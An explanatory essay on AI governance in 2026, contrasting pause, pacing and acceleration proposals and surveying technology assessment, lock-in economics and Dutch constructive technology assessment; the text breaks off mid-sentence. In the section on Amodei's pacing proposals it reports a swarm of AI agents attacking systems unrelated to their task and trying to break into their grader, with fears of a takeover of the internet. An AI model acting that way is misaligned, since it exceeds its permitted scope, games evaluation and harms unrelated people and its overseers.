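# Technology assessment and anticipatory governance as a middle path for AI between pause and acceleration

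## Pausing, pacing or accelerating AI, and the question of direction

Technology assessment is the systematic study of a technology's likely effects and the policy options for dealing with them, done to inform decisions. The US Congress set up the first office for it in 1972, and several European parliaments followed. Social scientists later developed two related approaches. In constructive technology assessment, analysts bring developers, users and affected groups together while a design is still open to change. Anticipatory governance is the attempt to build a society's capacity to manage a new technology early. Practitioners of all three approaches hope to change a technology's direction during its development.

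Most of the public argument about artificial intelligence (AI) in 2026 has concerned speed. Some people want companies to stop developing frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), others want them to slow down, and others want them to go as fast as they can. Technology assessment and anticipatory governance point to a middle path other than moderate speed, which is to change the direction of development, whatever its speed.

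### Calls to stop

The demand for a pause reached a wide public in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. No leading laboratory announced a pause. The letter is now mostly of historical interest, since the people who want a halt in 2026 no longer ask for a six-month pause.

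The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for two decades, wants a long global halt. The *Summary* of its governance research compares four courses: an international halt, an American race to superintelligence, light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects. MIRI considers only the halt acceptable because it thinks laboratories will soon build systems better than the best humans at every task, with no reliable way to steer them. It would begin with an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous projects and verify that nobody is running one in secret. MIRI argues that building this could take years, so even people who doubt the need for a halt have reason to start. Narrow AI for biology and medicine could probably continue under the halt.

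Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, holds a similar view. At a conference in New York in November, he called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exemptions for narrow systems such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Companies could keep selling access to their existing models. Hendrycks used to favour narrow technical rules but said he changed his mind because the companies had blocked them for years. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied on the same panel that a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

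The debate depends partly on how intrusive enforcement would have to be. MIRI's staff think that governments could do much of the enforcement by monitoring advanced chips, because the supply chain for them is so brittle. They concede that this approach would be much less promising if the supply chain expanded first.

A third version is conditional. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland (2026) proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing.

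### Amodei's proposals for pacing

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI systems had begun to do a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and progress had quickened sharply since the summer. He was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that was just as badly aligned might take over much of the internet.

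He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as such agreement could be verified. He wrote that none of this meant halting training or technical progress.

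In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for legislation with five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model each time they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside bodies that they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, and also an internal training run, that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
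3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, who would check whether its safety practices were adequate and worked as described.
4. A speed limit would apply to recursive self-improvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
5. The government would pace the frontier itself, by blocking the training or deployment of models that reached set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

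The rules would bind only companies at or near the frontier, and individual American states could go further in most areas.

Amodei also announced steps that Anthropic would take without waiting for a law. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models, though safety and security staff may use it at once, as Parekh (2026) noted in the newsletter post *AI*. Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model, the first large stage of building it, from November to January at the earliest. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, noted that the 14-day wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends and connected the gap with pressure from investors and rivals.

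Several rivals supported the September essay. According to Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Musk reposted it with the words "Dario is right", Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction correct and the details unfinished, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that progress, though still rapid, should be slower than it could be. On the day of the second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that they proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, which would cap the level of capability rather than limit the rate of progress, as a waiting period does.

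Much of the criticism came from people who want Anthropic to go further. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described more than 100 protesters calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock-market debut in November. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when he wants the car to stop. After reading the November essay, he thought 85 was a fairer figure than 50.

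Lifland quantified the same complaint. In his group's model, on the generous assumption that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week training delay would postpone automation by two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These are medians of wide distributions from a speculative model, so they are more useful for comparing the policies than as forecasts. Lifland still calls the waiting period promising and wants it longer.

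Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how much time safety work requires. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks the work would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, which in his view makes an international agreement necessary.

Other critics questioned whether Amodei should be the one to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing makes the risks worse but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

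### The case for speed

Acceleration is the position that companies should develop AI as fast as possible, with few limits. Its most powerful supporter is Donald Trump, who answered the September essay with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted in Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). He regards a slowdown as a gift to China. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also described himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI.

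Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told CBS that the United States should go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else". The fuller version in Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* includes his statement that Nvidia would never ship a product that was unsafe or not ready. He argues that market forces already reward safety, so new laws are unnecessary. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta makes a related but less plainly accelerationist case. He says that each laboratory should choose its own pace, and that liability for harm gives each one reason to train its models safely.

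The federal government has so far come closest to this view. In late September, Trump gathered the companies at the White House to sign an accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead while the industry polices itself. The signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators among them. Trump called the document morally binding. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only a start.

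### Speed and direction

Most of these people could state their position as a speed of AI development, from zero to as fast as possible. They seriously disagree about who should enforce that speed and for how long, but few of them say much about which AI systems companies should build, for what purposes, or under whose authority.

Imagine two worlds in which the capability of the best models rises along the same curve from 2027 to 2035. In one, four companies run general-purpose agents on their own servers. The agents work for days without supervision and deliver a finished result. The companies assign their staff to software and office work because these bring in the most money. A customer who dislikes a change in an agent's behaviour can accept it or leave.

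In the other world, developers reach the same capabilities in the same months, but they build systems that lay out their reasoning for a person to check and wait for approval before any step that is hard to undo. Health services and universities commission much of the work. Hospitals and city governments run the models on their own machines, and boards that include patients and employees rule on disputed uses. A graph of capability against time would look the same for both worlds, and a 60-day waiting period would slow them equally.

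The differences between these worlds, in how AI is designed, used and controlled, are already in dispute. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, objects to the humanlike character that Anthropic gives Claude, which he thinks amplifies the safety risks. Constantin reports Hendrycks's complaint that frontier companies other than Google assign few people to healthcare, and in some cases one person or nobody, because their revenue comes from coding. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomes pacing but insists that "a handful of entities" must not control it, and wants other countries and academic fields represented. Karpf argues more generally that regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others, and that without it development goes where the money is.

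Speed and direction affect each other. Amodei's waiting period would temporarily forbid one use of a model, AI research. Hendrycks's exemption for narrow models would steer investment towards them. The second imaginary world might in practice move more slowly, since checking takes time. MIRI's position also leads to a deeper objection. If nobody can control systems far more capable than humans, then both worlds end with the systems in power, and arguing over hospital boards is a distraction until a halt is in place. Anyone convinced by this should put speed first. The objection is much weaker if, as Amodei believes, the size of the risk depends heavily on how people build the systems. He writes that the industry must steer in the right direction and slow down enough to do it safely, though his five principles are almost entirely about safety, with little on what AI is for.

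Other middle positions combine speed and direction in different proportions. Under a conditional pause, work continues until a model reaches a specified dangerous capability, then stops until safeguards catch up. Amodei's fifth principle is of this kind. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, and he expects contested judgement calls wherever regulators have to assess a model's risk.

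Differential development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002, means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, for example by developing vaccines before the tools for making pathogens. It is explicitly a view about the direction of technology. MIRI's staff doubt that it would be enough, because AI makes a biological weapon easier to produce than to defend against. Advocates of resilience accept that powerful AI will spread and want society to absorb the damage better, through secure infrastructure and quick recovery from attacks. Resilience is compatible with any speed of AI development, and Hendrycks would have companies help patch critical infrastructure during the pause he proposes.

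### Why direction is hard to change

A technology trajectory is the path a technology follows over years, meaning which designs win, what people use them for, and who controls them. Trajectories tend to become harder to change over time. A hospital that has rewritten its records system around one company's agent, retrained its staff and signed a ten-year contract will not switch easily, even to something better. Lock-in occurs when switching becomes too costly, and economists have modelled how a series of individually sensible choices can lead to it.

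In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can change a technology cheaply in its early years, when they cannot yet foresee its effects, but that by the time they know the effects, change has become slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission of the 1900s, which considered the dust that cars raised from untarred roads their worst problem. By the time smog and road deaths had become impossible to ignore, whole cities and industries depended on the car. Both halves of the Collingridge dilemma are matters of degree, and there may be a period in which people know enough about a technology's effects and can still change it. Collingridge put little faith in better forecasting and advised decision-makers to prefer options they could later reverse.

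The argument over pausing AI involves both halves of the dilemma: evidence is scarce early on, and changing course is hard later. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because there was nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone effectively, and studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models, he says, provide plenty of evidence about what goes wrong. If he is right, evidence is now less of an obstacle, but commercial commitments have made changing course harder. By September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic has since become a public company with shareholders to satisfy. Signatories of the 2023 letter could fairly answer that these pressures grew because people waited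 for good evidence.

### Three approaches and four levels of influence

Each of the three approaches is a response to the dilemma. A technology assessment office is a standing body that studies new technologies for a parliament or government but has no power over them. Its staff gather evidence, consult experts and interested parties, and set out policy options, so that politicians know more while they can still choose.

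Constructive technology assessment, which Dutch researchers developed in the 1980s, moves assessment closer to the design stage. Analysts identify who is building a technology and who it will affect, write scenarios of how it might develop, and bring those people together before the design is fixed. They hope the developers will then change the product.

Anticipatory governance developed in the United States in the 2000s, largely around nanotechnology. Its practitioners explore several plausible futures rather than trying to predict one, involve the public in discussing them, and place social scientists in laboratories to work beside the researchers, so that institutions can respond to whichever future arrives. Evaluators embedded in AI companies somewhat resemble those social scientists, although their job is to check safety.

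Claims about the success of such work often fail to distinguish between very different outcomes. A four-level scale helps to separate them. The examples below all follow one invented study of AI tutors for schools.

| Level of influence | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Knowledge and debate | What people know or argue about | Teachers' unions and members of parliament cite the study when they discuss pupils' privacy |
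| 2. Political or funding decision | What a government or funder does | Parliament pays only for tutors that keep pupils' data inside the school |
| 3. Design of a product or project | What a developer builds | One company rebuilds its tutor to run on the school's own computers |
| 4. Trajectory | The path of the whole technology | Ten years later most tutors in most countries work that way, and other designs have disappeared |

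The higher levels are harder to reach and harder to prove, because many other causes could explain a market-wide change. Reaching one level doesn't automatically lead to the next. For example, a parliament can pay for local data storage and get it from a single supplier without changing anything elsewhere.

These approaches can be a workable middle path only if they produce findings in time to be used. If Lifland's estimates are even roughly right, the delays now available would last weeks or months, and an ordinary assessment that takes a year or two would describe models that companies had already replaced. The findings must also reach the people who make decisions about AI, who are a small number of executives and officials, along with the large customers and funders whose money shapes what companies build.

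Finally, the findings must change what those people do, and AI's recent history is discouraging on this point. Amodei already knew about the danger of recursive self-improvement and was convinced of it. He recommended that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days but, with competitors only months behind, adopted a 14-day wait for his own company.

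## What formal models say about steering early and moving slowly

Economists have studied the Collingridge dilemma with formal models, which describe a simplified world in equations. The modeller states who makes the decisions, what they know and what they stand to gain, then works out what they would do. The results apply to the real world only as far as the assumptions hold there, so models are most useful for finding out which assumptions the case for steering early, or for moving slowly, depends on.

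### How a small lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the standard account of lock-in in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which developed a model he had circulated as *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In the model, two new designs, A and B, compete to replace outdated equipment. People choose one at a time, in random order, as their old equipment wears out. They cannot wait or switch later. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each design also becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because its makers learn from experience. Economists call this increasing returns.

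An adopter's payoff from a design is a fixed amount, which reflects personal preference, plus a gain per existing user. Someone who prefers B will therefore choose A once A's lead in users, multiplied by the gain per user, exceeds the difference between the two fixed amounts.

Suppose hospitals are choosing between AI systems that run on the supplier's servers (A) and systems that run on the hospital's own machines (B). Half the hospitals value A 2 points more than B, half value B 2 points more than A, and each existing user adds 0.1 points to a design's value. A lead of 20 users is therefore worth 2 points, enough to offset a hospital's preference for the other design. Until one design leads by more than that, every hospital picks its favourite, and the lead rises and falls at random, like a running tally of coin tosses. On average, 400 hospitals will have chosen by the time one design is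 20 ahead. If A's lead passes 20, even the hospitals that prefer B choose A, so the lead keeps growing and B gets no more customers.

A government that wanted to revive B at that point would have to pay hospitals to choose it. The price depends on how far A has pulled ahead:

| A's lead in users | Subsidy to win a hospital that prefers B | Subsidy to win a hospital that prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
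| 20 | 0 | 4 |
| 50 | 3 | 7 |
| 100 | 8 | 12 |

At a lead of 50, for example, A's extra users are worth 5 points. A hospital that prefers B values that preference at 2 points, so the government has to make up the other 3. Winning over these hospitals would only stop the lead from growing, since the rest would still choose A. To shrink the lead, the government must also pay hospitals that don't prefer B.

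A subsidy has much more effect at the start. If the government offered 1 point to every hospital that chose B from the first day, A would need a lead of 30 to lock in, B would need a lead of only 10, and B's chance of winning would rise from one half to three quarters. The same 1 point, offered when A was already 50 ahead, would not change a single decision. Arthur therefore advised governments with a clear favourite to tilt the process towards it at the outset, as Denmark did with its early wind turbines. He thought that a small subsidy later on achieves nothing, and that a large one may drive out the dominant design and lock in the other.

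These numbers illustrate one half of the Collingridge dilemma, the rising cost of control. The other half is ignorance, which Arthur discussed but left out of the equations. When 1 point is enough to make a difference, it may be unclear whether B deserves it. He cited the controversy over solar energy subsidies as an example, and warned that exploring many unproven designs is also expensive.

The market does not solve the problem by itself, because the design that wins early can be the worse one. Arthur thought this might have happened with cars. Petrol engines gained a temporary edge over steam between 1896 and 1898, when one or two better petrol engines appeared. Manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol, and steam never caught up, although a NASA study in 1970 concluded that a steam car could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. Arthur's suggestion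 can't be tested directly, and he left open how much of the real economy behaves like his model.

The result also requires that returns keep rising. If the gains from extra users level off, both designs can survive. If each new user makes a design more expensive, as when hydroelectric companies run out of good dam sites, the market settles into a predictable split and small subsidies always have some effect. AI has features of both rising and falling returns. Staff training, software and habits build up around whichever system is popular, but scarce chips could make that system more expensive as it gains users.

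In Arthur's model, nobody owns the competing designs, but AI companies own theirs and can charge low prices to gain an early lead. Customers may also choose the system they expect to win, and Arthur suspected that these expectations would usually make lock-in worse.

### Adopting slowly to learn about harm

In Arthur's model, adopters never discover that a design is harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) make that possibility central in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, where they ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses, but nobody knows at first whether it does. If a disaster is coming, it will strike at an unknown date, so each year without one makes people a little more confident that the technology is safe.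 When a disaster strikes, some of the industries that have switched cannot go back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

An industry should switch to a new technology when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is in the near future, how likely the industry is to be stuck with the technology, and how much it would lose if it were. The industries with the least to lose should switch first, and the others should follow, slowly to begin with and faster as confidence grows.

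In the illustrative calculation, the initial chance of a disaster is 20 percent, the average wait for one is 20 years, and half the industries could not go back to the old technology. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent.

In the model, faster progress calls for slower adoption because distant losses are discounted at 4 percent a year. If damage grows at 3.8 percent a year, its present value falls by only about 0.2 percent for each year it lies in the future. In the most vulnerable industry, the damage would be five times output. If that industry were stuck with the technology from the start, it would lose about 336 years' worth of its current output at the slower growth rate and about 2,050 years' worth at the faster one. Waiting a little longer sacrifices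 only a small part of the benefit, most of which lies in the future.

The result reverses if the damage would be smaller than the technology's benefits. Faster progress then justifies faster adoption, though still not all at once. The calculation also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, so it doesn't apply if AI makes the economy grow by 10 or 20 percent a year.

Private companies in this model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for social media platforms, which would then be among the first to adopt. A tax at the same rate in every industry delays everyone but cannot change the order, so it produces the best outcome only if the industries that could do the most harm to society would also suffer most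 themselves. Taxes set industry by industry can correct both the speed and the order. Keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until some later date is a cruder rule, but it also improves on doing nothing.

### When people can undo the harm

This argument for caution depends entirely on irreversibility. If every industry could return to the old technology, the expected loss would disappear from the calculation, and each should adopt the new one as soon as it became more productive.

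Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger by waiting, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that people discover harms only through use, and that wider use makes harms easier to spot.

His model has two periods. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and that there is a 40 percent chance it is harmful and also does damage of 3 in each. Using AI everywhere in the first period has an expected value of 1 minus 1.2, a loss of 0.2, but it also reveals whether AI is harmful. There is a 60 percent chance that it is harmless, in which case society keeps it and gains 1 in the second period. Otherwise society drops it. The expected second-period gain of 0.6 outweighs the first-period loss, so a society that can reverse its decision should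 adopt AI at once.

A society that cannot reverse adoption would face the expected loss twice, so it should not adopt AI. If the odds are slightly better, with a 35 percent chance of harm, its best choice is to adopt AI at a little under half scale and expand later if nothing goes wrong.

Laboratory testing would remove the reason to hurry, since society could learn without taking the risk. Gans thinks this works for medicines and building materials but less well where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A test might find that generative AI demotivates students by making their work harder to assess, but miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but do damage once everyone uses it.

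Whether to speed up or slow down can therefore depend on the use. A hospital can stop using a diagnostic program next month if it has kept staff who know how to work without it, but nobody can recall a model whose files are already on thousands of private computers. Governments and developers can also influence whether they will be able to reverse a decision, which gives some formal backing to Collingridge's advice to prefer reversible options.

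### Speed limits that change with the evidence

People learn about AI both by building it and by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models both kinds of learning, while their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), models only learning by building. Both papers assume that a company cannot scale a technology back down, because people do not forget what they have learned, such as how to build a bomb.

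In the 2026 model, the company decides at each date how far to scale up a technology that is either beneficial or harmful. It knows at least as much as the regulator, and usually more. It also has a stronger incentive to scale up than society does, because it captures an outsized share of the gains or bears too little of the harm. The regulator can respond with taxes, caps or both, and can revise them over time.

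An adaptive speed limit caps the level the technology may reach by each date. The company may not exceed the cap and pays nothing if it stays at or below it. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology, given the public evidence, and adjusts the cap as new evidence arrives.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this policy. The first is that no other policy has a better worst case. Whatever the company learns privately, and however much it wants the gains, society does at least as well as if the regulator had controlled the technology directly using only public evidence. A company that scales up to the cap does what the regulator would have done, and one that stops short must have a reason, such as bad news the regulator has not seen. Because the company is more eager to scale than the regulator, news bad enough to make it stop is also bad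 enough that society would want it to stop.

The other theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to its announced policy. Suppose that it announces a tax that falls as the company approaches the cap. A company with bad news might scale up anyway to save money. The regulator would then prefer to scrap the discount, and a company that foresaw this would not believe the original announcement. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy among those with the best worst case that the regulator would never have reason to replace, whatever had happened so far (apart from variants with extra payments that do not affect anyone's behaviour). Both results still hold if waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer.

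The theorems support a cap that moves with the evidence over a fixed delay or a tax. Amodei's fifth principle, under which the government would block models that reached capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, is fairly close to such a cap. The theorems cannot be used to decide whether a waiting period should last 14 days or 90, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They also think, with hindsight, that the 2023 call for a pause was premature, because people have since learned a great deal from more powerful systems, which have not caused significant harm.

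### Which innovations to encourage

Models of directed technical change deal with what innovators choose to work on, whereas a speed limit applies to a technology as a whole. In these models, companies invest where they expect the most profit, so research goes towards products with large markets or high markups (the gap between price and cost), regardless of the effects on everyone else.

Suppose a company can afford only one of two projects. Software to replace call-centre staff would earn it $15 million but be worth only $12 million to society, after subtracting displaced workers' losses. An assistant for nurses would earn it $11 million but be worth $20 million to society, since patients and hospitals would keep much of the benefit. The company picks the call-centre software. A rule that delays both projects by a year would not change that choice, but a grant of slightly more than $4 million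 for the nurses' assistant would.

In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), Daron Acemoglu builds a model of this kind and estimates it with results from earlier studies. He finds that distortions in the direction of innovation can be substantial in industrial automation, health care and energy, and that correcting them could bring sizable benefits. He calls the evidence suggestive. It rests partly on rough estimates of markups and side effects.

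Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz apply similar reasoning to work in *Steering Technological Progress* (2026). They argue that workers should prefer innovations that make people more productive instead of replacing them, are used to produce goods in which wages make up a large share of the cost, and help workers who earn relatively little. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek contrasts driverless vehicles, which could eliminate millions of jobs and offer little to the displaced drivers, with augmented-reality devices that guide less skilled workers through complex tasks, which would make those workers more valuable. He suggests lower taxes on labour, taxes on some technologies that purely replace workers, a say for employees in companies' choices of technology, and a review of the likely effects on jobs before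 governments fund research.

Some innovations are hard to classify. A device that lets a novice do a technician's job may raise the novice's pay and lower the technician's. Given Korinek and Stiglitz's attention to relative income, this would still count in the device's favour, though the technician might reasonably object.

In this model, steering is worth more where social safety nets work badly, because a government that can easily compensate the losers has less need to prevent their losses. Steering at first becomes more useful as technology reduces the value of human labour. Past a critical point it becomes less useful, and governments should rely more on redistribution and steer towards human well-being rather than productivity at work. Korinek thinks that steering now would allow time to build the institutions for that future. The chance to protect jobs by steering could therefore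 pass even if no design were ever locked in.

Korinek and Stiglitz's approach requires some confidence about which innovations are good. Gans suggests a form of steering that requires less confidence, funding a variety of AI architectures even while one dominates. If serious harm appeared in the dominant one, regulators would have an alternative to switch to. He cites the history of nuclear power, in which military needs influenced the choice of reactor at the expense of safety and efficiency. Funding a variety of architectures partly answers Arthur's worry about ignorance, although somebody still has to decide which neglected designs deserve the money.

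### Rival countries and uninformed regulators

The models of speed all have one regulator and no foreign competitors. Adding a rival that refuses to slow down would weaken the case for caution wherever harm crosses borders, because a country that held back would give up the benefits and might suffer the disaster anyway. But if people learn about harm mostly through use, as Gans assumes, a cautious country could also learn from its rival's mistakes without having to make them itself. That would work well for something like the effect of AI tutors on students, which stays largely within the country that uses them. It would help little against a swarm of agents spreading through the internet.

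The models also leave out how a regulator would learn the risks, an omission more relevant to technology assessment. Acemoglu and Lensman's ideal taxes require a regulator to know how much damage AI could do in each industry and how likely each industry is to get stuck with it. They consider some such knowledge realistic, and point out that the European Union's AI Act, in its proposed form, already sorted AI systems by whether their intended use was high-risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo protect the regulator from secrets that the company keeps, but their regulator still starts with a sound estimate of the odds and the stakes. If that estimate is badly wrong, the regulator will set the cap in the wrong place, and the guarantee will be worth much less.

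An assessment office or a workshop with developers might supply some of this knowledge if it could distinguish between uses and update its findings as the evidence changed. The regulators in these models also act on whatever they learn and face no political consequences for doing so.

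## Constructive technology assessment and what its workshops changed

The regulators in these models need to know, while a technology's design is still open, what harm it might do. Practitioners of constructive technology assessment (CTA) try to learn this in meetings between developers and the people their work will affect, and the developers can act on it without waiting for a regulator.

### Origins in Dutch technology policy

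In the early 1980s, experts usually assessed a technology after engineers had designed it. They forecast its effects, often with complex models, and reported to policymakers. In a 1984 memorandum, the Dutch government asked instead for assessment that would run alongside decisions about technology and help people work out what they needed from it. Two years later it set up the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment (NOTA), which commissioned research on constructive technology assessment (CTA) and supported the academics developing it.

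The historian of technology Johan Schot (2001), in *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development*, gave two reasons for moving assessment into the design stage. First, experts are poor at predicting how people will respond to a technology. Early telephone companies, for example, sold the telephone as a practical tool, tried to discourage chatting, and took some time to realise how much business it could bring them. Second, designers build their own assumptions about users into a product. Carmakers invite drivers to try a new model and ask about comfort, speed and acceleration, so they learn that drivers want more of each. They do not ask drivers to define the problem themselves or to try other ways of getting around.

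There was also an institutional reason for constructive technology assessment (CTA). Rip, Schot and Misa (1995) proposed it as a new way of managing technology in society in *Constructive Technology Assessment*, the opening chapter of the book that set out the approach. They argued that industrial societies have separated the promotion of technology from its control since the nineteenth century. Some ministries fund new technologies, and others regulate them later, knowing much less than the developers do. Conventional assessment helps the regulators catch up. Schot and Rip (1997), in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, described CTA as a shift from assessing the impacts of new technologies to broadening their design, which means letting more people and considerations influence it.

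CTA has no fixed goal, such as less pollution or more privacy. Participants decide what is desirable as they go along, and Schot assumes that a broader process will usually produce better results. He judges an exercise by whether participants keep anticipating social effects throughout the project, whether they recognise that every technical choice is also a social one, and whether they learn. Deeper learning includes questioning what they want as well as finding out how to get it. He doesn't expect them to foresee everything, so he recommends designs that people can change later. One example is a waste disposal site whose design allowed changes to reduce the risk while planners and local groups were still negotiating what "safe" meant.

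NOTA tried CTA with companies in a project called PRISMA, which encouraged them to adopt cleaner technology. Some firms began to allow for environmental effects in their designs, and the ministries in charge of clean technology shifted their emphasis from filtering pollution to preventing it. PRISMA therefore affected a political decision and the design of products, the second and third levels of influence. But the firms mostly made small, easy changes, and they did not bring users or environmental groups into the design, as CTA requires. After an evaluation in 1992, NOTA became the Rathenau Institute and turned towards advising parliament and organising public debates. It gave CTA much less attention from about six years after launching it, and universities carried on most of the work.

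### Three strategies

Schot and Rip identified three strategies for influencing a technology during its development. One is technology forcing, in which an authority sets a standard that existing products cannot meet and leaves developers to work out how to meet it. In 1990 California required 2 percent of the cars that large manufacturers offered for sale there in 1998 to be free of emissions, rising to 10 percent in 2003. Carmakers began to develop electric models, but in 1996 the regulators dropped the early targets because batteries were not ready. Schot thinks a well-designed standard can make developers, users and regulators respond to one another without meeting, though a badly designed one may only push companies towards the quickest technical fix.

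Strategic niche management means protecting a promising design from full competition for a while so that developers and users can learn from it. In the 1990s, the Swiss town of Mendrisio subsidised small electric vehicles and let residents see how they fitted into daily life. Danish support for early wind turbines gave a new design time to improve. As in Arthur's model, such support has the most effect when it comes early. The risk is that the protection continues after people have learned that the design doesn't work.

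The remaining strategy is to create places where developers can meet the people their work will affect, which Schot and Rip call loci for alignment. For example, the organisers of the Dutch government's Sustainable Technology Programme, which began in 1993, asked whether new protein foods could replace meat and so reduce environmental pressure. Several ministries, Unilever and Gist-Brocades supported the work. Representatives of universities, supermarkets, manufacturers, consumers, environmental groups and ministries met three times. They described how people might use such foods, negotiated over taste and values, and agreed on minimum standards for a good substitute.

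In these meetings the developers learned that they had paid too little attention to taste and texture, and they redirected some of their research. Several of the companies and universities then started new research programmes on the options the group had proposed. This is the most influence that Schot documents for a CTA meeting. The participants made funding decisions and changed the content of research projects, though he does not report that a product reached the shops. The companies had supported the exercise because they were already interested, so it is unclear how much they would have done anyway. CTA did not continue into the new research programmes.

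### A workshop exercise, step by step

The largest trial of the meeting-place strategy was in NanoNed, a nanotechnology programme run by eight Dutch research institutes. In 2002 its acting director, David Reinhoudt, noticed that American officials were discussing the social effects of nanotechnology. He asked Arie Rip to spend a million euros on studying them and required only a few pages as a proposal. Rip's group of doctoral and postdoctoral researchers then organised almost twenty workshops, on subjects including food packaging, drug delivery and flexible electronics.

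Rutger van Merkerk's *Intervening in emerging nanotechnologies* (2007) describes one exercise and its outcome in detail. The exercise ran from May 2005 to February 2006 and covered only medical diagnosis with the lab-on-a-chip, a small device that moves fluids such as blood through tiny channels to analyse them.

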